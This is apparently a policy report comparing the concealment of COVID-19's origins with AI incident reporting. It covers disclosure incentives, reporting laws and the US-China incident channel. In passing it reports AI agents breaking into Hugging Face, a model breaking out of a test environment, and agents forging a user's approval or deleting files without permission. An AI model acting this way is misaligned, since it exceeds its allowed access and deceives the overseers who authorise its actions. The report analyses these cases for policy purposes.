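Some of the evidence no longer exists. Officials closed and disinfected the Huanan market from 1 January 2020, and no investigator is known to have tested the live mammals most likely to have carried the virus. In May 2020, a Chinese health official confirmed that some laboratories had destroyed early samples, and said this was for safety. Other evidence probably survives in China. WHO (2025) lists hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals in Wuhan's markets, and information about laboratory work and safety. China's disease-control agency collected swabs from the market in 2020 but released their genetic data only in 2023.

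Foreign blame may explain some of China's later refusals, but not the losses of January 2020, which came before the accusations. The 2021 American assessment attributed Beijing's lack of cooperation partly to uncertainty about what an investigation would find and partly to frustration that other countries were using the issue to apply political pressure. These motives are hard to separate from outside. China did cooperate on one question after the 2021 study. Its scientists tested 43,850 stored blood samples from Wuhan donors and reported no sign of infection before December 2019. That result suited Beijing, and outsiders have not been able to check the raw data.

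American officials have withheld evidence too. SAGO asked for the data behind the US government's reports and did not receive it. In August 2026 David Morens, a former adviser to Fauci, pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy (CBS News, *David Morens, former NIAID adviser, pleads guilty in COVID-19 records scheme*, 2026). He had tried to conceal emails about the origins of the pandemic, according to *Former Fauci adviser Dr. David Morens pleads guilty to concealing COVID-related records* (Carlson and Stein, 2026). The plea doesn't show where the virus came from, but it establishes that he hid records, which has made it harder to tell the public that only one side concealed anything.

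### Scientists' reluctance to speak

Chinese scientists faced pressure from their own government. Besides the action against Li and Zhang, CNN reported that two Chinese universities posted notices on their websites in spring 2020 requiring official approval before papers on the origin of the virus could be published. Those rules are direct evidence of control over what scientists could publish, although nobody outside China knows how many papers they stopped.

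Western scientists came under pressure from opposite directions. In the University of Sydney's *COVID conspiracies hamper our ability to prevent next pandemic* (2025), virologists who argued in 2020 for an animal origin describe political attacks on their paper. In a 2021 *Nature* survey of 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19, 15% said they had received death threats. The respondents chose to take part and had discussed all aspects of the pandemic, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the origins dispute.

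Scientists who took the laboratory hypothesis seriously also had reasons to be cautious. In February 2020, prominent colleagues condemned "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin in a letter in The Lancet. Erdman testified that the American virologist Ralph Baric gave intelligence officials slides that mentioned a possible laboratory leak, and two days later gave them a version without that discussion. Erdman does not establish why. He also alleges that the CIA damaged the careers of analysts who favoured a leak, and that one senior analyst refused to work any further on COVID-19.

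The members of SAGO from China, Russia and Cambodia asked not to be listed as authors of its report, and a fourth member withdrew his name and resigned two weeks before publication. The report gives no reasons. Some of them may simply have disagreed with it, as did the Cuban member, who objected in a footnote to any evaluation of a laboratory incident.

### Governments' reluctance to report

South Africa is the best example of a country suffering for a prompt warning. On 24 November 2021 it reported a new variant to WHO, which named it Omicron two days later. On 25 November Britain announced a halt to flights from South Africa and five nearby countries, and the European Union and the United States soon imposed restrictions too. South Africa's foreign ministry compared this to punishing the country for its skill in sequencing genomes. Dutch authorities then found Omicron in samples from 19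 and 23 November, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. The restrictions hurt South African tourism at the start of summer and disrupted deliveries of chemicals that the country's laboratories needed to track the variant.

Nobody had accused South Africa of causing Omicron or hiding it. Foreign governments imposed the travel bans out of caution, so a warning can harm the country that issues it even when no one assigns blame. The case is weaker evidence that such harm deters governments from reporting, because South African scientists went on to report two further Omicron lineages, BA.4 and BA.5, in 2022. A country with less confident scientists or a more secretive government might have decided to stay quiet after seeing the bans, but the bans do not prove that any did.

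### Sverdlovsk, 1979 to 1994

In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory and raised the matter publicly in 1980. Such a leak would have suggested a breach of the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. People do catch anthrax from infected meat, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson considered the Soviet explanation plausible for years.

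President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, and the Russian authorities let Meselson and a team of researchers into the city. The KGB had confiscated hospital records, but local pathologists had hidden tissue samples and notes, which indicated that victims had inhaled the bacteria. For *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994), the team interviewed relatives and survivors to map where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip within about four kilometres downwind of the military site. Livestock had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away, and the line matched the wind direction recorded on 2 April. Of the 77 patients the team identified, 66 had died.

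Establishing what happened at Sverdlovsk therefore took 15 years, the collapse of the Soviet state and two pathologists willing to hide evidence from the KGB. Yeltsin's confession alone would have left room for doubt, since he had reasons to discredit the old system, but other scientists could check the map. Washington was right about Sverdlovsk. In 1981 it also accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxin weapons to its allies in South-East Asia, partly on the evidence of yellow spots on leaves, which Meselson helped show were bee droppings. The Sverdlovsk case shows that a state can hide a laboratory accident for more than a decade, but it is not evidence that China has done so.

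### What changed in the health rules

The main rules on reporting outbreaks are the International Health Regulations, which countries rewrote in 2005 after China concealed the spread of SARS. A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency, and WHO can follow up unofficial reports without waiting for the government to notify it. Countries must also avoid restricting travel more than necessary and justify major restrictions to WHO. The regulations set no penalty for breaking these travel rules, so South Africa had no remedy when other countries banned travel from it after it reported the Omicron variant in 2021.

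The 2024 amendments, in force since September 2025, add a higher alert level called a "pandemic emergency" and a committee to help countries carry out the rules. The Pandemic Agreement of May 2025, which passed by 124 votes to none, is meant to give countries a reason to share samples and genetic sequences. In return, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20% of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of that as a donation. Countries left the details to an annex and could not sign the agreement until they had agreed on it. The United States rejected the amendments, stayed out of the agreement and left WHO in January 2026.

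Neither text lets WHO enter a laboratory without the government's consent, so a refusal like the one in 2021 could happen again. SAGO's 2024 investigation framework may help a little more. It lists six kinds of study for any new pathogen, including one that checks for laboratory accidents. If investigators ask for laboratory records after every outbreak, the request is less of an accusation. But the framework is only guidance, and a government that fears the findings can still refuse.

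Vora (2026), in *Forget about COVID-19's origins*, argues that American leaders should stop fighting over where the virus came from because the fight undermines prevention. He is right that they can tighten controls on the wildlife trade and risky research without settling the origin. But if the inquiry ended now, governments would learn that they can end an investigation by withholding records for long enough.

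### Where the comparison with AI fails

SARS-CoV-2 soon spread to almost every country, so scientists anywhere could sequence it and study its evolution without China's permission. After an AI incident, outsiders usually need the developer's permission to examine the evidence. But the developer can copy its logs exactly and keep them for years, whereas nobody can now test the animals that were at the Huanan market. AI investigators could therefore have much better evidence than virologists do, provided that the developer keeps the logs and gives investigators access to them.

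An AI system also has no natural origin, so investigators would know that a developer built it, whereas people still disagree about whether a laboratory was involved in the origin of COVID-19. The penalty for reporting an incident would differ too, depending on how the system was released. Other countries could block a company's online service, much as they blocked flights from South Africa after it reported the Omicron variant, but they could not recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

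The largest difference between AI incidents and COVID-19 is that AI incidents have done far less harm so far. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach five days after the victim disclosed it, but nobody had died. That admission is weak evidence of how a company or its government would behave after an AI accident that killed thousands of people.

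## When honest reporting of AI incidents becomes costly

A developer that discovers a failure in its own AI system has to decide whether to tell anyone. Disclosing the failure may drive away customers, bring lawsuits and give foreign critics something to use. Staying quiet avoids these consequences unless somebody else finds out, and then the developer has to answer for both the failure and hiding it. Rivalry between states can change the consequences of either choice.

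### An illustrative model

A simple model makes the comparison explicit, although its numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Let D be the cost of disclosing an incident, p the probability that outsiders discover it if the developer stays quiet, and S the extra penalty for having concealed it. A developer that discloses pays D for certain. A developer that conceals pays D + S if outsiders find out and nothing if they don't, so its expected cost is p(D + S). If it cares only about its own costs, it discloses when

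D < p(D + S), which is the same as p > D/(D + S).

Suppose that p is 0.3 and S is 10. If D is 2, the expected loss from concealment is 0.3 × 12 = 3.6, which is more than 2, so the developer does better to disclose. The threshold for p is 2/12, or about 0.17, which is below 0.3. If D is 6, the expected loss from concealment is 0.3 × 16 = 4.8, which is less than 6, so the developer conceals the incident. The threshold has risen to 6/16, or about 0.38, which is above 0.3.

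A regulator who wants the second developer to disclose could raise the penalty S above 14, or raise p above 0.375 by inspecting companies and protecting whistleblowers. Keeping reports confidential might also work, if it brought D below about 4.3.

Rivalry can either discourage or encourage disclosure. If foreign officials and newspapers exploit every admission, D might rise from 2 to 6, which on its own would lead the developer to conceal the incident. But those rivals may also be looking for failures. If their search raises p from 0.3 to 0.5, the expected loss from concealment is 0.5 × 16 = 8, which exceeds 6, so the developer still discloses.

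The model leaves out several factors. A developer can only disclose what it has noticed and understood, and OpenAI took days to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Disclosure is also rarely a yes-or-no choice, because a company can tell the victim but not the public, or publish part of the story and wait to see whether anyone asks for the rest. D can even be negative, since a report that a model escaped from a test is also advertising for the model's capabilities. Within the company, an engineer who wants to publish and a lawyer who objects face different consequences. Most seriously, the developer's calculation leaves out harm to others. If other companies have the same flaw, they may suffer badly from the developer's silence even when the developer itself does not.

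The model is still useful for judging how much credit a confession deserves. By the time OpenAI identified its agents, Hugging Face had already announced the breach and notified law enforcement. Discovery was almost certain, and when p is 1 the model predicts disclosure however large D is. A better test of OpenAI's candour is how it handled the warning signs its staff saw in May and early July, which outsiders were unlikely to learn about. OpenAI did not publish these until late August, though the delay may be due as much to misunderstanding as to concealment.

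### What the reporting rules require

Governments can change a developer's incentive to report incidents by making reporting compulsory. The table compares four sets of rules that apply to AI developers now or will soon.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The reports; the public summary is anonymous |
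| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Reports go to officials, not to the public |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a code of practice | Trade secrets and other sensitive information |
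| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Provincial internet regulator; sector regulator and police for critical infrastructure | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Everything, unless officials choose to publish |

Under California's law, as published on the legal site Counsel Stack, a developer's first report needs only the date, a short plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later. Members of the public can also report incidents. In an emergency, the developer sends the 24-hour warning to the appropriate police or safety agency. These reports are all exempt from California's public-records law, as are those that employees make under the state's whistleblower rules.

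Confidentiality lowers D because customers, competitors and foreign newspapers don't see the report, but D stays above zero. The Office of Emergency Services and the state's attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and national security. Company lawyers will also know that the attorney general, who may handle these reports, enforces the law.

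California can fine a developer that stays silent about an incident up to $1 million for each violation. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in the trade publication The Paypers, puts New York's maximum fine for a first violation at the same amount. These fines are too small to change whether the largest developers report an incident, so S has to come mainly from the damage to a company's reputation when outsiders expose its silence. The EU, however, can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A company with $40 billion in yearly revenue could owe $1.2 billion, which is enough to affect what its lawyers advise.

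The rules would have treated the July breach very differently. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were responsible. California's SB 53 allows 15 days for a report, until 4 August, though it probably didn't require one here because it defines loss of control narrowly. New York's law, had it been in force, would have allowed 72 hours, until 23 July. The European code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, until 25 July. OpenAI published its admission on 21 July, before all three deadlines.

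China's deadlines are far shorter. The measures took effect in November 2025 and cover anyone who runs a network, including AI companies. They apply to faults and human error as well as attacks, once the damage reaches a set level, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data. If the incident is serious enough, the provincial regulator has an hour to tell the national one. Companies face heavier punishment for late, false or missing reports, but may be treated leniently if they took reasonable precautions and reported on their own initiative. In the model's terms, the measures both raise S and lower D. Even an alarming AI failure may fall outside them if it harms no network or data.

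So China does have a system for reporting failures. Beijing may well learn of a serious one sooner than Sacramento or Brussels would, but foreign governments learn nothing from either the Chinese report or the Californian one. Earlier Chinese rules on software flaws also put informing the government first, as Alibaba found after it reported the Log4j flaw.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into effect, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy. Lawmakers don't yet know which rules would work, so the law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives officials the means to check them. Confidential reports suit that purpose well, but they are much less useful for settling an international argument because nobody abroad can see them.

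Incident reports might also never reach California. SB 53 lets a developer follow a federal reporting standard instead if the state's Office of Emergency Services judges it at least as strict, even if that standard doesn't require reporting to California. This option remains theoretical while the federal government relies on voluntary arrangements.

### Does rivalry suppress reporting?

The best-known argument that China hides accidents is *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, a 2023 Foreign Affairs article by Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley. They argue that accidents are the biggest risk from Chinese AI, because the government has a record of tolerating technological hazards and covering up disasters, and because Chinese developers are under pressure to catch up with American ones. China's handling of SARS and the first weeks of COVID-19 shows that this record is real.

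But those cases are poor evidence that rivalry causes concealment. Chinese officials hid SARS when relations with Washington were far calmer than they are now, and foreign blame over COVID-19 came only after the first concealment. Local officials had their own reasons to keep bad news from their superiors. Drexel and Kelley give good reason to expect China to hide a serious AI accident, but it might do so even if the United States had no AI industry. Pressure to catch up could make accidents more likely without making them harder to report.

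American developers' behaviour in 2026 is evidence against a strong form of the claim. By 24 July, both the Global Times and *Qiushi*'s website had used the Hugging Face breach to criticize the American approach to AI. OpenAI still published a detailed technical report a month later, in Chinese as well as English. It would probably not have translated the report if Chinese commentary had been its main fear. However, the breach was already public, and OpenAI was under heavy pressure from American executives.

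Anthropic's disclosure in April that Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of a test environment is better evidence, because outsiders were less likely to discover an event inside the company's own testing. Ordinary commercial interest could explain this disclosure too, since Anthropic sells advanced models and the escape showed how advanced this one was. We can't tell from either case how many incidents the companies did not disclose.

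Rivalry may affect which incidents companies report more than how many they report. In September, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped an actor linked to Iran from using Claude to compile targeting material on the US Navy. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) lists what the actor had collected, including ship and aircraft transponder identifiers, information about military personnel, and websites that reveal naval movements. The actor had also directed Claude to research weaknesses in ships' satellite terminals. Such a report does an American company little harm at home, because the culprit is a foreign adversary and the company caught it. Reporting a failure of the company's own safeguards, with no adversary involved, is much less attractive. If companies choose what to disclose on this basis, the public record will overrepresent foreign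 attackers relative to ordinary failures.

Developers have plenty of reason to stay silent about incidents even without a foreign rival, because disclosure can hurt them at home. Uber, the American taxi-app company, paid hackers $100,000 in 2016 to keep quiet about the theft of data on 57 million people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating the company over an earlier breach, so admitting the theft would have been especially damaging. New managers disclosed it a year later. Uber paid $148 million to settle with the American states, and a court convicted its former security chief of obstructing the FTC.

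AI companies now face similar risks. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026) reported that the state had sued over the July breach, less than three months after OpenAI published its technical report. The suit alleges that inadequate safeguards made the breach foreseeable. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026), the FTC has demanded documents from both companies, reportedly including some on safety incidents. These actions have legal force that a hostile column in the Global Times lacks. The victim and the police already knew about the breach, so silence would not have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit. But a lawyer reviewing the next incident report will remember this case and want to remove sentences that a prosecutor could quote.

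Domestic politicians exploit AI incidents as readily as foreign ones do. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), an announcement from California's governor, cited "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. Newsom used the announcement to accuse President Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". In July, *Qiushi*'s website had drawn much the same conclusion about American regulation. Newsom, however, had the power to act on his criticism. His advisers recommended wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development and state authority to order an emergency shutdown. They also proposed letting the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

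Some developers have asked for stricter rules. Four days before releasing its technical report, OpenAI called for California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The request may have been an attempt to win back goodwill, or to shape a law that was likely to change anyway. It also makes sense under the model, because a company that confesses alone can lose customers to competitors that look cleaner. Requiring every company to report reduces the relative harm of each confession.

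Rivals also make concealment harder. American government testers published the weaknesses of DeepSeek's models, and China's industry ministry warned users about the data that Claude Code sends to remote servers. Anthropic reported how easily its testers bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards. All three cases concern products that a rival could download or run, so rivalry probably raises p for flaws in released models and software. It raises p much less for a failure inside a company's own network. Intelligence services might discover such a failure, but they would often keep it secret to protect their sources.

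Rivalry discourages reporting most clearly through its effect on the law. Opponents of a California AI safety bill warned that it would let China take the lead. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, though he gave other reasons. In September 2026, amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, he ordered state agencies to draw up new safety rules that revive parts of it, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Federal officials still use the China argument against regulation, and their own framework for AI companies is voluntary. A company with no duty to report incidents faces no legal penalty for staying silent about them.

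There is stronger evidence that lawsuits, investigations and lost business discourage companies from reporting incidents than that foreign blame does. Governments may behave differently because a rival's reaction matters more to them. A government has more reason to delay reporting if it expects an accusation as well as losses like those South Africa suffered after reporting the Omicron variant.

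### The Chinese ship

A near miss in the spring of 2026 directly involved a rival and became public only through a leak. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 18 September) that an intelligence report containing a false claim produced by an AI chatbot had circulated in the US military during the war with Iran. The claim was that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

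According to Schuler's summary of the CNN story, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Commanders received a document that looked like any other and began preparing to intercept the ship.

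Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes the central passage of CNN's story. Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and a third source said military planes were in the air. Officials looked into the intelligence report only just before the operation, found that AI had helped produce it, and called the operation off. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

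The sources are anonymous and the Pentagon did not reply to CNN's questions, but several people agree on the main events, which makes those fairly credible. The remark about a war is one person's opinion of what might have followed, although Slashdot's headline presents it as fact. Boarding the ship would have caused a serious quarrel with Beijing, but the two governments could have stopped well short of fighting. It is also convenient for an organisation to blame a chatbot when its own staff have made mistakes. The analyst failed to check the answer, and commanders sent up aircraft before anyone examined where the claim came from.

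The story changed as it spread. CNN did not specify what the ship was actually carrying or where it was bound, according to an agency report in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Ten days after CNN's story, the Chinese commentator Wang Zhiyuan (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), wrote that, according to the false report, the ship was taking the parts to Iran. He also credited a senior analyst with stopping the operation. The summary above his article on the technology site Huxiu dated the events to September 2025, several months before they happened. Naming Iran makes the American mistake sound more specific than the published evidence allows, though it is a natural guess during a war with Iran.

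Beijing seems to have made little of the case, though it had grounds for complaint. Wang reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, asked about the case, said only that they were not aware of it. That may have been true, since the ship's crew could have sailed on without knowing that anyone had planned to board, which would have left China no way to expose the failure itself.

None of the four sets of rules would have exposed this case. California's and New York's laws apply to the companies that develop frontier models, not to a military analyst who uses one. The EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and China's measures cover networks in China. Secrecy law also reverses the penalty in the model, because an American official follows the rules by hiding a classified mistake from the public and risks prison by revealing it without permission. Discovery depends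 on people willing to take that risk, and in this case it took several months.

Some of that secrecy is defensible, because a full public account might have revealed which signals the United States intercepts and how an enemy could plant false information for a chatbot to find. But commands could warn one another about such errors without telling the public. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before, and that the military has no joint guidelines for catching them. Schuler likewise describes different organisations using different systems and safety procedures. Each command may have been learning about these errors separately, or not learning about them at all.

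### What incident databases inherit from the news

Researchers usually study how often AI fails by using public databases, which depend heavily on journalists. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, point out that many of the AI Incident Database's sources are newspaper articles. They collected 2,724 articles on 529 of its incidents from 2017 to mid-2023, or about five per incident. An event that no journalist covers is much less likely to be recorded.

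Reporters can publish what a company would prefer to hide, but newspapers also choose which risks to write about. Allaham and colleagues gathered 31,252 articles on AI published between January 2022 and October 2024 by news outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out articles describing effects of AI and to sort the negative ones by type of risk.

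Social, economic and environmental risks were the most common type overall but took up a substantially smaller share of coverage in India and Israel. Coverage also varied by politics. Right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious actors and misuse, while left-leaning ones wrote most about social, economic and environmental harm. A database that drew mainly on one of these groups would therefore tend to contain more of the incidents that group prefers to cover. Allaham and colleagues studied articles, not database entries, so the size of this effect on the databases is unknown. Editors can also correct for it by looking for neglected cases.

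The study's own gaps illustrate the problem. It includes only articles in English and none from Chinese outlets. The researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they had selected, because the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages. A collection built this way would miss an incident covered only by a Chinese-language newspaper, or only by an expensive financial one.

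Such gaps can distort comparisons between countries in either direction. American companies publish reports on their own failures and English-speaking journalists follow them closely, so a simple count could make American AI look more dangerous than Chinese AI. American accusations of Chinese hacking and copying are also in English, and could make China look like the main source of misuse. *Qiushi*'s complaint in November was about unnamed open-source models, so a database editor could do almost nothing with it.

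Automated databases can also make incident counts misleading. *AI Escapes Control in US, Sparks Security Fears*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, combines news of AI software escaping control with warnings from American officials. According to the entry, the officials described possible extreme measures, including military action, to stop China from reaching AGI first. AI wrote the summary and classified the whole entry as a hazard. No harm has occurred, according to the accompanying explanation, and the danger lies partly in how governments might respond. The label is defensible under the OECD's definition of a hazard, but a researcher who counts hazards would include political talk about the rivalry along with technical failures, and might then cite the total as evidence that AI systems are becoming more dangerous.

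Published totals of AI incidents differ widely because their sources count different things. Wang's commentary cites Stanford University's AI Index, which drew on the AI Incident Database to report 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 the year before. He also cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which counted 1,664 cases of AI acting out of control by 9 August 2026, including 306 in July, nearly double the June figure. His examples include agents that forged a user's approval or deleted files without permission, and he notes that most cases did no real damage. The think tank relies largely on users' online posts, so its count includes small events that newspapers would not report.

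Neither increase shows by itself that AI is becoming less reliable. Many more people were running agents in the summer of 2026 than a year earlier, which would produce more failures even if each agent had become safer. News coverage of the Hugging Face breach throughout the second half of July may also have prompted people to post about misbehaviour they would otherwise have ignored. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how many tasks agents performed, and the developers hold that information.

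California will soon publish incident figures that don't depend on journalists. The state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official listing, lists the first annual report on critical safety incidents as due on 1 January 2027. The report will combine cases and remove names, and SB 53 bars it from including anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Because the law defines a critical incident narrowly, the first total may be very small. A reader in Beijing would then be unable to tell whether American developers had few serious failures or had reported few of them.

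## What the disputes have done to US-China talks on AI safety

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI risks in May 2024. In September 2026, less than three weeks after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. A company's confidential report to Californian or Chinese authorities does not reach the other country's government, which has to rely on its rival for a warning.

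### From Geneva to Washington

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans came from the White House and the State Department, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese side. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Both called the discussion constructive, but they held no second round before Biden left office. Biden and Xi reached their most concrete agreement on AI in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

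Donald Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in mid-May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to Lim and Kok. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists, referred to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels announced there. On 7 September, the day before the American advisory on model copying came out, the state-run site China.com.cn reported Beijing's position that the two governments were communicating about AI.

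The talks went ahead despite the disputes. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's economic policy, in New York. Bessent told reporters that the two countries now had an AI dialogue, which might meet again in two months. He also said the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges in the wider trade consultations "candid, in-depth and constructive".

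Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September. According to Xinhua's readout, Xi said the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and should keep AI under human control. Trump called AI important to humanity's future and supported further talks. The headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasted Xi's call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs. On 25 and 26 September, the governments published their agreement on the dialogue and the channel. Two days later Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, as The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported.

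By then, trade negotiators had taken over the AI talks from the diplomats who handled them in Geneva. In a headline on 24 September, China's commerce ministry called the New York session the "first dialogue" on AI, although both governments had also described Geneva as a first meeting. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the "competent department" without naming it, according to Beijing Daily. Moving the talks to trade negotiators gives them the attention of powerful officials on both sides. It also ties them to negotiations over tariffs and farm goods, where a quarrel could delay work on AI warnings.

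### The Shenzhen meeting and the November dialogue

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said Washington wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, and said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Exchanging test methods would be more ambitious than setting up a warning line, because a test for dangerous skills also reveals which skills its designers worry about.

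Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language readout, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI *anquan* (safety or security) risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The readout does not mention the incident channel or the dialogue. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) used "safety" for Xi's appeal in the headline and "security" in the line below it.

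Washington described a more specific result. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xinhua's readout contains only Xi's general remark about human control, so the military pledge rests on Bessent's account.

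Bessent also varied the wording of the pledge, speaking first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The broader version would seem to rule out a missile defence system that fires without waiting for approval, while the narrower one might allow it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Human involvement is also a weak safeguard by itself. An analyst and several commanders were involved when the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's error.

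It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"), a 24 November column in the business publication Caixin, still described it as scheduled for that month (Abiri, 2026). Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the US government may regard the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. But neither Xinhua's readout nor Reuters' report of Bessent's CNBC interview mentions a separate session on AI, so there is no agreed result to compare.

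### "Super intelligence" and "AI"

The White House published its text of the September agreement in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published a separate text the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| Point | Washington's text | Beijing's text |
|---|---|---|
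| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese accounts are almost identical in substance. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, which he adopted because he dislikes the word "artificial". But the White House also said that the two sides had agreed to use the term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Neither Beijing's text nor Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), which uses "AI" throughout, supports that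 claim.

Xinhua later made a small concession. In September it had translated Trump's remarks with the ordinary Chinese term for AI, but its November readout reported him asking for more cooperation on farm products, energy and *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), or "superintelligence", while Xi still spoke of AI. Chinese editors were apparently willing to attribute the word to Trump but not to adopt it.

The name could cause practical trouble because specialists use "superintelligence" only for a system far more capable than people at almost everything. An official could use that narrower meaning to argue that a chatbot's mistake or a break-in by today's agents is not an "SI incident" and requires no warning. Nobody in either government has made that argument, and the White House plainly means AI in general. A definition in the channel's rules would settle which incidents are covered, whatever name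 each side used.

### What would set off a warning

Neither government has published such rules. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Bessent's descriptions could imply different thresholds, since he spoke in September of incidents that could threaten national security and in November of "serious incidents". The Hugging Face breach would count as a serious incident, but whether it could have threatened national security is debatable, because the agents attacked a private company and found little of what they were searching for.

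The two sides also have to decide who judges severity. If the government where the incident began decides alone, it can avoid embarrassment by rating its own failures as minor. But a government with the right to demand an explanation from the other might use the channel to gather information about a competitor's models. Specialists disagree about what counts as loss of control, so officials have no agreed definition to adopt. A low threshold would also produce so many notices that staff might overlook a serious one.

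How quickly one government can warn another depends on what companies tell it. OpenAI took days to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so Washington could not have sent Beijing an accurate warning during the attack, however good the line between them. American federal officials still depend largely on voluntary reports, whereas Chinese network operators must report some incidents within an hour. Lim and Kok rightly stress private-sector involvement, which they describe as a key element that the plan lacks.

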